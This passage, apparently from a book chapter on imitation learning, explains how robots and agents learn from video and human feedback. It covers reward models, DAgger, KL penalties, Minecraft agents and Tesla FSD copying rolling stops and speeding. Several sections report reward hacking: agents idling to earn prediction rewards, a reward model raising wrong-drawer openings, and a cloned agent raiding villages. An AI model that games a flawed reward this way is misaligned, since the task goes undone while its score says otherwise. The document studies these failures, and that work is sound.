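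The same happens if the learner is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose the person spills half the time when she pours from a height. She loses an average of one point per high pour whether the rule deducts two points per spill or one point per high pour, so we can't tell from her behaviour which rule she follows. A steadier robot that spills one time in ten would lose an average of 0.2 points per high pour under the first rule and a full point under the second.

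Skalse and Abate also prove that people who behave almost identically can have very different rewards. Someone who picks the left cup 50.1% of the time and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, and it would take around a million choices to tell them apart reliably. This result is less worrying than it sounds because their measure of distance between rewards ignores how strong a preference is, and a person who is nearly indifferent loses little if the robot hands her the wrong cup. The payments of 990 and 1,000 points are also contrived, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might exclude such cases. But the restricted set would still have to include the person's true reward, which nobody knows.

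### Better models, more evidence and questions

Researchers have tried to make the behavioural models more realistic. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists projects that add human biases by hand and others that learn the behavioural model from data. Learning the model still requires either an assumption, such as that people are close to rational, or some tasks whose reward the researchers already know. For instance, if they ask someone to make tea as quickly as possible, they can measure how she falls short of that goal, though she may fall short in different ways when she makes tea for herself.

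Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards carefully and combining them with other sources of evidence. They also point to methods that train an agent to act cautiously in case its reward is wrong. A robot unsure about the tap on the lid could skip it, since tapping the lid later is easy, but should be slower to throw away the tea bag.

The most direct source of evidence about a person's goal is the person herself. If she explains that the lid sticks, her answer settles something that a thousand clips could not. But people's answers about their goals and mistakes aren't fully reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed the values people reported, and in which people failed to recognise their own biases. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the alternative.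 These findings are a good reason not to treat a person's account as final, but it is still worth asking her about something as simple as a kettle.

### Checkpoints from YouTube

Many projects compute a reward directly from video instead of modelling the person. Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018) for three Atari games in which points are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning makes almost no progress.

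YouTube recordings differ from the game's own screen in size and colour, and some have text on top. To compare them, Aytar and colleagues trained a network to turn each frame into a list of numbers. It learned by estimating how far apart in time two frames were, and how far apart a frame and a snippet of sound were. The sound drew the network's attention to important events, such as picking up a key. They then placed a checkpoint at every sixteenth frame of a single video and paid the agent

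$$r = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if its screen is similar enough to the next checkpoint} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent could skip at most one checkpoint at a time. It didn't need the game's own points to beat the average human player.

| Game | Average human | Agent with checkpoints only | Agent with checkpoints and game points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
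| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

Aytar and colleagues don't report any agent that collected checkpoints without making progress. Requiring agents to collect checkpoints in order makes this harder, because an agent can't earn the same one repeatedly. In a kitchen, though, a robot meant to make tea might satisfy the checkpoint for a full cup by filling it with cold cola, which looks much like tea. As in behavioural cloning, actions that take longer in the video also count for more, because they span more checkpoints.

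### Rewarding what a video model expects

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced VIPER, which scores whether the agent's behaviour looks like the videos as it unfolds. A network first learns to predict the next frame of expert videos. The agent then receives

$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where x stands for a frame and p is the probability that the network gave to the frame that actually followed. Without access to the tasks' own rewards, VIPER came close to expert performance on 15 simulated control tasks and did well on seven Atari games. On six robot-arm tasks, it beat an agent trained on the tasks' own rewards, which arrive only after a long series of correct actions. The videos came from trained agents and motion-planning software rather than from people, so they contained few of the habits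 and distractions of web video.

A probable video isn't necessarily a good one. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, although nobody would expect to see it. Its log-probability is about −511, compared with −673 for a typical sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails, so an agent rewarded for probability would try to produce heads every time. VIPER therefore adds an exploration bonus, without which the agent's behaviour collapsed.

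Escontrela and colleagues found two other cases in which the score did not reflect how well the agent was doing the task. The robot arm in the videos moved so little between frames that the network gave a high probability to an arm that stayed still, and agents trained on this reward rarely moved. The researchers fixed this by using only every fourth frame, which made the movement easier to detect. In the Pong videos, the expert's opponent never scored, so the network had learned to predict a zero on the scoreboard. When the opponent scored against the agent, the agent often began to play erratically. Hiding the scoreboard during the network's training made the agent more stable.

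Escontrela and colleagues warn that when the surroundings or the demonstrator are erratic, an agent may come to prefer predictable situations. In a kitchen, a closed kettle is easier to predict than splashing water, so a robot could earn a good score by standing beside the counter, much as OpenAI's early Minecraft clones stood idle.

### Models that score progress

The newest reward models take images and a written instruction and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that these models are in demand because a signal at the end of an attempt shows whether the robot succeeded, but not whether it was getting closer, standing still or undoing its own work.

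The usual training label is the fraction of the demonstration that has passed:

$$\text{progress at frame } t = \frac{t}{T}$$

where T is the total number of frames. In the three-minute tea clip, the label is one third after a minute and two thirds after two. If the person spent the whole of the second minute on her phone, the label would rise just as fast. *Yuheng* (2026) reports that such labels make models too optimistic about attempts that have stalled or gone backwards.

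In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deal with this partly by adding comparisons. Their model, which shares the paper's name, learns which of two recordings better completes an instruction. Some pairs contain a success and a failure. Others match a demonstration with a version of it played partly backwards, or with a recording of a different task, for which the correct progress score is zero. The training data contain more than a million recordings of people and of 21 kinds of robot, including kitchen footage. Across several uses, including reinforcement learning and filtering demonstrations, robots succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often with Robometer as with the best alternative.

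General-purpose models make more obvious errors. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 Google model designed partly for estimating progress. It gave full marks to a robot holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel, and two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *Large Reward Models* (2026) measured how such errors can affect a policy. It collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks on real robots, scored them with Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, and cloned them with more weight on the high-scoring ones. Success rose on two tasks but fell by 11.6 percentage points on stacking a can and by 28.4 on opening a drawer. A model specialised for scoring progress gave more consistent improvements. A stricter threshold can also help. In *VLAW* (2026), accepting an attempt as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability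 above 0.8 substantially reduced false successes.

A perfect progress score can still mislead a robot if the developer turns it into a reward carelessly. It seems natural to pay the robot for each increase in progress. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) shows that this changes the objective when the robot discounts later rewards, because early progress becomes worth more than late progress. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9. A robot that grabs the kettle clumsily reaches 90% progress on its first step, but can't tip the kettle from that grip and never finishes. It earns 0.9. A careful robot reaches 50% on the first step and finishes on the fifth, which earns it

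$$0.5 + 0.9^4 \times 0.5 \approx 0.83$$

so the reward favours the robot that doesn't make tea. Multiplying each new progress score by the discount factor before subtracting the old one removes this distortion, for the same reason that the 990 and 1,000 points cancelled. But the payments then have no lasting effect on what is worth doing, so the robot also needs a separate reward for finishing.

Most of these results concern robots' own recordings. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that the results don't show whether scores learned from first-person human video would bring the same benefits.

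### When success and the wrong behaviour rise together

Developers usually trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and if the robot's success rate rises during training. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case where a reward model passes both checks while the robot learns to do the wrong thing more often.

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. Their starting policy sometimes opened the middle drawer, sometimes the upper one and usually neither. They trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, some on Robometer's scores and others, for comparison, on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then ran the policies on a real arm. In the table, "wrong drawer" means that the robot opened the upper drawer and failed to open the middle one.

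| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, corrected | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect in simulation. On the real arm, the differences in success are too small to interpret, but the increase in wrong-drawer errors is large enough to interpret.

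Robometer looked accurate because most failures were easy to recognise. It scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

To explain the result, Luo and colleagues use a formula for training with a *KL penalty*, a term that charges a policy for departing from the policy it started as. The best policy under such training changes the share of each outcome according to

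$$\text{new share} \propto \text{old share} \times e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the robot starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures, which score 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2 on average. With λ = 0.5, and every attempt scoring its group's average, the new shares are about 34%, 25% and 41%. Successes score highest, but wrong drawers still nearly double, because they replace attempts that score far worse.

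The rule can predict failures before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube with a decoy cube nearby, and its starting policy chose between them by position. Each time it stacked the decoy, it missed the chance to stack the red cube, so training would make decoy stacking more common only where it scored higher than stacking the red cube. Luo and colleagues predicted an increase in one of three arrangements. After training, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

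Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute reward *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that this condition is extremely strong if an agent can follow any policy, including random ones, and useful substitutes will generally fail it. The drawer experiment shows a problem this definition can miss. If the true reward counts only successes, it rose along with Robometer's score, and a developer would notice nothing wrong unless they cared about the upper drawer and measured how often the robot opened it.

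The correction in the table's last row removes the credit for moving the wrong object. Before Robometer scores an attempt, software redraws the images with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, so opening the upper drawer earns no credit. This worked for both tasks, but it depends on an instruction that names everything the robot should move. "Make tea" doesn't mention the kettle or the cup, so the software would put both back in the images and erase the evidence that the robot had made tea. Someone would have to list the objects that count, and the cloth would belong on the list only if wiping the counter was part of the task.

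## Correcting a copied policy with rewards and human feedback

After a robot has learned by copying people in videos, its developers can watch what it does and train it further. They can ask an expert what it should have done, reward it for good results, or have people judge which of two attempts was better. Each method adds information that the footage lacked, but corrects only behaviour that the expert or judges consider wrong or that earns a low reward.

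### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

A clone's small errors take it into situations that its demonstrator never recorded. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the method that Ross and colleagues designed to fill this gap:

1. Record an expert performing the task, and clone a policy from the recordings.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and save the situations it reaches.
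3. Ask the expert what she would do in each of those situations, and add her answers to the dataset.
4. Clone a new policy from the whole dataset and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

Suppose the first clone of the tea-maker holds the kettle 5 cm too far to the left. She always poured directly over the cup, so her recordings contain no example of moving a misplaced kettle back. In step 3 she answers "move right", which gives the next clone an example to learn from.

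The earliest policies may make so many mistakes that they mostly reach situations a better policy would never meet. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert control some of the steps while the robot collects data, as long as her average share of the steps shrinks towards zero over the rounds. They found that having her act only in the first round often works best.

They also prove a guarantee. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

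$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

where J is the expected total cost, π* is the expert, T is the number of steps and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. The number ε_N is the lowest average error that any single candidate policy could have achieved across all the situations collected. If ε_N is 1 in 10,000, u is 5 and the task has 1,000 steps, the middle term is 0.5, compared with about 50 for plain cloning in the worst case. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. And if the expert acts on something the camera doesn't show, ε_N may stay high however many rounds there are.

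DAgger trains the learner to agree with the expert, so it removes mistakes the learner has added but keeps the expert's own. If the expert taps the lid whenever she picks up the kettle, she will probably answer "tap the lid" in the new situations too.

### Paying for each step towards a diamond pickaxe

Training with a reward doesn't require anyone to know the right action. OpenAI used a reward in its Minecraft project after cloning a policy from web video. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. Skilled players usually take more than 20 minutes. A player has to chop wood, build a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone and a stone one to mine iron, smelt the iron in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and find diamonds.

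Baker and colleagues rewarded 15 items along the way, including these:

| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 |

The rewards for bulk items were small so that the agent wouldn't pile up planks instead of building a table. But they could still mislead it. The quickest way to earn the stone reward was to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needed a table to make the next pickaxe.

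Training took about 1.4 million games, or roughly 27 years of continuous play. The result depended heavily on the starting policy and on a KL penalty for departing from it.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost nothing, apart from occasional sticks |
| Cloned from web video | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
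| Cloned, then trained further on early-game clips | Yes | Every item, with a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Cloned, then trained further on early-game clips | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The random policy failed because it almost never earned a reward to learn from. To collect one log, a player facing a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive frames. A policy that randomly presses the button half the time will do this about once in a billion billion attempts.

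The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57% and 15% of games, though they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent, in 12%. So the agent outperformed people at some tasks shown in its training videos, while the original clone fell far short of human performance.

Baker and colleagues rewarded the agent for obtaining items. They included torches because people place them to see better and to keep enemies away, but the agent rarely placed any. The reward also didn't depend on how the agent treated villages. The original clone had taken items from village chests, and a version trained on recordings of people building houses raided villages more often. The pickaxe reward would have discouraged a raid only if the raid wasted time.

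### What the penalty preserves

Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 games. The agent could still make the four items its starting policy could already make, but nothing further. Baker and colleagues think the agent forgot skills that had not yet earned a reward, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was getting better at chopping wood. The penalty kept those skills available until the agent needed them.

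In its usual form, a KL penalty changes the objective for a single choice to

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where π₀ is the copied policy, π is the new one, r(a) is the reward that follows from action a, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy follows the rule that Luo and colleagues applied to the wrong drawer:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

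For two actions, this means that

$$\frac{\pi(\text{tap})}{\pi(\text{no tap})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{tap})}{\pi_0(\text{no tap})} \times e^{\,(r(\text{tap}) - r(\text{no tap}))/\beta}$$

Suppose that 95% of the people in the videos tap the kettle lid, so the copied policy taps it with odds of 19 to 1. If the robot earns the same reward either way, the last factor is 1 and it goes on tapping 95% of the time. To bring tapping down to 5%, the odds have to become 1 to 19. That is a change by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361, so not tapping has to earn more by

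$$\beta \ln 361 \approx 5.9\beta$$

| Share of attempts with a tap after training | Extra reward needed for not tapping |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 50% | 2.9β |
| 5% | 5.9β |
| 1% | 7.5β |

If a cup of tea earns one point and β is 0.1, the developer would have to deduct about 0.6 points per tap to bring the tapping rate to 5%, but most developers wouldn't think to deduct anything.

The penalty depends only on how often the copied policy did something, so it preserves pointless habits like tapping the lid in the same way as useful skills like smelting iron. It also makes behaviour that was missing from the videos hard to introduce. If the copied policy checks the water level once in a million attempts, raising that to half of all attempts requires the reward for checking to exceed the reward for not checking by about 14β.

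The formula isn't exact for OpenAI's agent, because its penalty compared the two policies in the opposite direction. With that penalty, for a single choice, a habit that doesn't affect the reward still keeps its 95% probability, but cutting it to 5% takes a reward gap of about 19 times the penalty's weight. OpenAI also reduced the weight after every round of training, from 0.2 to about 0.03, so that the agent could eventually move as far from the copied policy as the reward required. Reducing the weight makes it easier to remove faults that lower the score, but gives the agent no reason to drop a habit that doesn't affect it.

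### Minecraft tasks that people judged

A program can reward an agent for making a pickaxe by counting items, but nobody has a formula for scoring how beautiful a waterfall is. The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set four Minecraft tasks with no reward function: finding a cave, building and photographing a waterfall, penning animals beside a village house, and building a new house in the style of the village. Teams received a short English description of each task and recordings of people doing it. The descriptions of the two village tasks included an instruction not to harm the village, for example by attacking villagers, damaging houses or taking animals from existing pens.

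To rank the agents, the organisers showed a judge videos of two players attempting the same task from the same starting point and asked which did better. A rating system then turned thousands of these choices into scores.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the winning team, KAIROS. The team cloned a policy for walking around, trained a network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise features such as caves and animals, and wrote rules by hand for much of the rest. Judges also voted its agent the most human-like.

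The third-place team, NotYourRL, tried to learn a reward from comparisons between clips. Because it ran short of time, it generated the comparisons automatically, assuming that people always did better than its agent, that its agent did better than random play, and that later clips were better than earlier ones. The model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left the reward model out. This isn't very surprising, since a model can learn to distinguish a person's play from a bot's without learning what makes a good waterfall.

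In the 2022 competition, teams could start from OpenAI's cloned Minecraft policy. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team GoUp won by combining this policy with object detectors and hand-written scripts. Its agent built houses, for instance, by following fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors.

| Player | Average score, 2022 |
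|---|---|
| Two expert humans | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.13 |
| The organisers' cloned policy | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 |
| Random agent | −1.35 |

KAIROS and KABasalt tried to learn rewards from human preferences this time, and both finished slightly below the organisers' clone. I think this is only weak evidence about preference learning in general, because the rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and KABasalt put much of its effort into making the software work together. But the organisers had hoped to encourage learning from feedback, and the winning entries in both years used hand-written knowledge of the tasks.

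*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes what the 2022 judges had to do. They chose the better player, justified the choice in at least 100 characters, and answered specific questions about each task. For the waterfall task, these covered the location and the photograph. GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as often as people did but did worse on both, which a count of waterfalls would not have shown.

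For the village tasks, the judges had to say whether each player had harmed the village. This measured unwanted behaviour separately from success, which few imitation projects do. But a low harm score means little by itself. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do badly on every question except the one about harm, because an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages anything. The official ranking came from the judges' overall choices, so harm affected it only as much as each judge thought it should. Judges could also count only the damage they noticed in the video.

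### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined rewards with human corrections to train a robot policy called π\*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025). The company began with tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations rather than human video. The robots then attempted tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an operator took over to fix a mistake.

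The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the attempt ends in success} \\ -C & \text{if it ends in failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where C is a large number. A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. If an action leads to a better outcome than this network predicted, by more than a set threshold, the training data label it "positive", and otherwise "negative". The policy trains on both kinds with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes to work, it always receives the label "positive", so it favours the actions that turned out well.

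Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and handling varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Amin and colleagues also tried to remove one particular fault. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time without operator corrections. This is good evidence that practice can remove a specific fault with fairly little data, although someone first had to notice the collar problem and make it part of the definition of success. The espresso task also counted spilling the coffee as a failure, but its success rate doesn't distinguish spills from running out of time.

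The penalty of one point per step can also remove faults that nobody listed. A robot making tea would score higher if it stopped tapping the lid, since tapping takes time. But it would gain much more by not letting the tea brew, unless whoever scored the attempts tasted the tea.

The operators' corrections have a different weakness. The training process labels every correction "positive", regardless of what the second network predicted. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they acknowledge that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent quality. If an operator taps the lid while rescuing the kettle, the robot learns that tapping is good.

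*Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that doesn't need operators' corrections. The researchers trained three networks on videos of people: a policy, a model that predicts what an action will change, and a model that estimates how close a scene is to success. They then adapted the two predictive models using the robot's own successes and failures. When the robot fails in a way it could recover from, the system proposes several corrective actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds the most promising one to the training data. The average success rate on seven real-world tasks, including opening a rice cooker and putting socks in a drawer, rose from 40% to 81%.

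On five of these tasks, the system succeeded in 85.3% of attempts, compared with 61.3% for Physical Intelligence's method. Both methods were tested without the operator corrections that Physical Intelligence normally uses. Chen and colleagues measured success rates, which wouldn't reveal a problem like the wrong drawer. Their system could have such a problem because it uses a learned estimate of progress to choose corrections.

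Operators' takeovers can also correct a policy without any reward. Guo and colleagues use takeovers to train a small network that corrects a large policy, which stays fixed. When they tested it in 2026 on plugging a connector into a socket, two hours of human data raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, a better result than either a takeover-based version of DAgger or a reinforcement learning method that also uses human help. The network updates after each attempt with a takeover, so the operator can see within hours whether her corrections are working. For models whose weights a developer can't change, they put the corrections into the model's instructions instead. On a set of simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.6% through changes to its instructions alone.

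Unlike a written reward, takeovers let an operator object to something she hadn't thought of beforehand. If the robot swings the kettle over a sleeping cat, she can grab the controls even though the reward has no term for cats. Guo and colleagues expect takeovers to become rarer and performance to improve when correction succeeds. But takeovers can also become rarer because the operator has stopped paying attention, and an operator who taps kettle lids herself is unlikely to step in when the robot does it.

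## Driving learned from human drivers: law and custom

Driving, unlike making tea, is governed by written laws, so it is unusually easy to see where copying people departs from following the rules. For example, drivers must stop completely at stop signs, but many slow down and roll through. Developers also avoid the problem of missing actions, because a car can record its driver's steering and pedal use along with the view from its cameras.

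Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's cars have rolled through stop signs, at first because engineers programmed them to, and later because a neural network learned to drive from people who roll through them.

### A rolling stop written by engineers

In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to an early version of FSD. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla's report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car could cross a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if seven conditions were met. For example, the driver had to have enabled the function, no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists could be nearby, and every road at the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.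 If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

Tesla met with the regulator twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal (2022). The regulator could read the seven conditions and object to them, and Tesla could switch the function off.

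In February 2023, Tesla issued another recall, covering all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta, partly because they still might not stop completely at junctions and didn't always follow speed limits, Fortune (2023) reported.

### Learning from drivers who don't stop

In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12 of Tesla's FSD, which replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a neural network. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that the network learned from videos recorded by Tesla cars and had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, cited Tesla's data and said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted. Even so, at one junction the car slowed down but rolled over the painted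 line.

The 0.5% depends on how strictly Tesla defined a stop, but it gives an idea of how much correction such a habit needs. If full stops make up 0.5% of the examples, the odds of a full stop are 1 to 199. For an ideal clone to stop fully 99% of the time, training has to raise the odds to 99 to 1. One way is to give each full stop more weight than each rolling stop, by a factor of

$$199 \times 99 = 19{,}701$$

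A developer could instead discard the rolling stops, which would leave only one example in 200. But the drivers who stop fully may mostly be waiting for another car, so the remaining examples might include few stops at empty junctions. Collecting new demonstrations from drivers told to stop every time would avoid this. With either method, someone has to decide that the law matters more than the habit, because the recordings mostly show the habit.

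### Asking to exceed the speed limit

Tesla now has to defend its network's driving to European regulators. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, and Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium followed, according to Claims Journal (2026). EU-wide approval requires a vote by member states.

Tesla's *Article 39* submission, named after the provision under which the company seeks exemptions from the usual rules, describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla argues that this way of driving is incompatible with traditional regulations based on fixed rules. The last of its five requested exemptions would let FSD drive at a speed that suits the surrounding traffic "in certain cases", even above the speed limit it has detected.

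To support this request, Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test cars. In every sample, FSD had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way ahead or behind. Tesla compared the car's speed with the median and highest speeds of the surrounding vehicles. It excluded samples in which the car's speed or the median traffic speed was below 25 km/h, which left 680.

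The car was travelling at or below the median speed in 98% of these 680 random samples and slightly above it in the other 12. It was never faster than the fastest vehicle, so the true rate at which it exceeds that vehicle's speed is probably below 3/680, or about 0.4%. This is reasonable evidence that FSD rarely outpaces the traffic around it.

Comparing a Tesla's speed with the median and maximum speeds of other vehicles doesn't show that its speed was appropriate. If there is only one other vehicle, its speed is both the median and the maximum, so a Tesla that follows one speeding driver at 70 km/h through a 50 km/h zone passes both tests. Tesla also concludes that the function corrects for wrongly detected speed limits. But the selection criteria didn't require the detected limit to be wrong, and a comparison with other cars can't show that it was, because drivers also exceed limits that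 were detected correctly.

### Collision rates and easier miles

Tesla's broader safety argument is that cars using FSD crash less often. Its main measure is the ratio

$$\text{IRR} = \frac{\text{collisions per mile with FSD}}{\text{collisions per mile with manual driving}}$$

where IRR stands for incidence rate ratio, and a ratio of 0.5 means half as many collisions per mile. The comparison covers nearly 2 billion miles driven with FSD in North America in 2025. Against manually driven Teslas with features such as automatic emergency braking, the ratio for major collisions was 0.31 on main through roads, 0.50 on busier town streets and 0.60 on small local roads.

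Comparing each type of road separately matters because 63% of FSD's miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the manual miles. But Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that FSD makes no difference to safety, and that drivers on a given type of road have one collision per million easy miles and five per million hard miles. If 90% of FSD's miles are easy, compared with 50% of manual miles, the ratio is

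$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 5} = \frac{1.4}{3.0} \approx 0.47$$

so FSD appears to prevent more than half of all collisions. Nobody has shown that the real difference in difficulty is this large, and FSD may well reduce collisions. Tesla itself says that readers should treat the results as associations, not as estimates of cause and effect. They also describe the network together with a supervising driver, and they don't isolate the effect of exceeding the speed limit.

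EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) reports that ten of eleven traffic-safety researchers consulted by Reuters called Tesla's self-published statistics misleading marketing. They were reviewing an earlier claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers, so their criticism doesn't automatically apply to the comparisons by type of road. The Dutch regulator, RDW, also had evidence from more than 1,000 of its own test runs and from a comparison with recent Teslas that didn't use FSD, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

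In Europe, Tesla's test cars drove about a million miles with FSD and had no collisions that Tesla attributed to the system. Trained drivers also drove about two million miles manually without a collision, so these totals can't show which is safer. Tesla recorded the manual driving, which it calls "Golden Manual" data, to train the network. Tesla could therefore choose whom to copy, as OpenAI did by paying Minecraft players, instead of relying on whoever happened to be recorded.

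Tesla also tested FSD repeatedly on fixed routes in six European cities. It counted a test as failed if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation.

| Situation | Tests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 92.9% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 92.9% |
| Highway exits | 861 | 94.1% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 97.5% |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 98.9% |
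| Pedestrian crossings | 47,474 | 99.7% |
| Giving way to trams | 1,181 | 100% |

Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. Bus lanes and stop signs had the lowest pass rates of all 24 situations, and drivers often break the rules for both when nothing is in the way. This pattern would be expected if some of that habit had survived the special training. But highway exits had the next-lowest pass rate, and no obvious bad habit explains those failures, so the table doesn't show the cause.

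### What US regulators are investigating

In October 2025, the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas equipped with FSD, covering an estimated 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. Most of the reports involved cars entering junctions against a red light or moving into lanes of oncoming traffic. In six reported crashes, the car drove through a red light and collided with other vehicles. Some cars appear to have stopped completely at the light and then set off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where the regulator understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem.

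The investigation has moved slowly. When NHTSA extended a deadline in January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible violations (NHTSA, 2026). A keyword search had found these records, and many had nothing to do with a violation. By September, the regulator had about 80 reports, but the case was still a preliminary evaluation and hadn't led to a recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

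In a second case, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 cars and includes links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October 2026 to decide whether to grant it. The resume lists no crashes.

Neither case shows that imitation caused the violations. People seldom stop at a red light and then drive through it, or turn into oncoming traffic, so a system that copied them would seldom do so either. The network might have misread the signal or responded to the wrong cue, such as a car in the next lane pulling away. The robotaxis could more plausibly have learned to speed near schools from people, but they may instead have failed to detect that the lower limit was in force. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need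 to know what the network detected and how people drove in similar training examples.

### Adding a penalty for crashes

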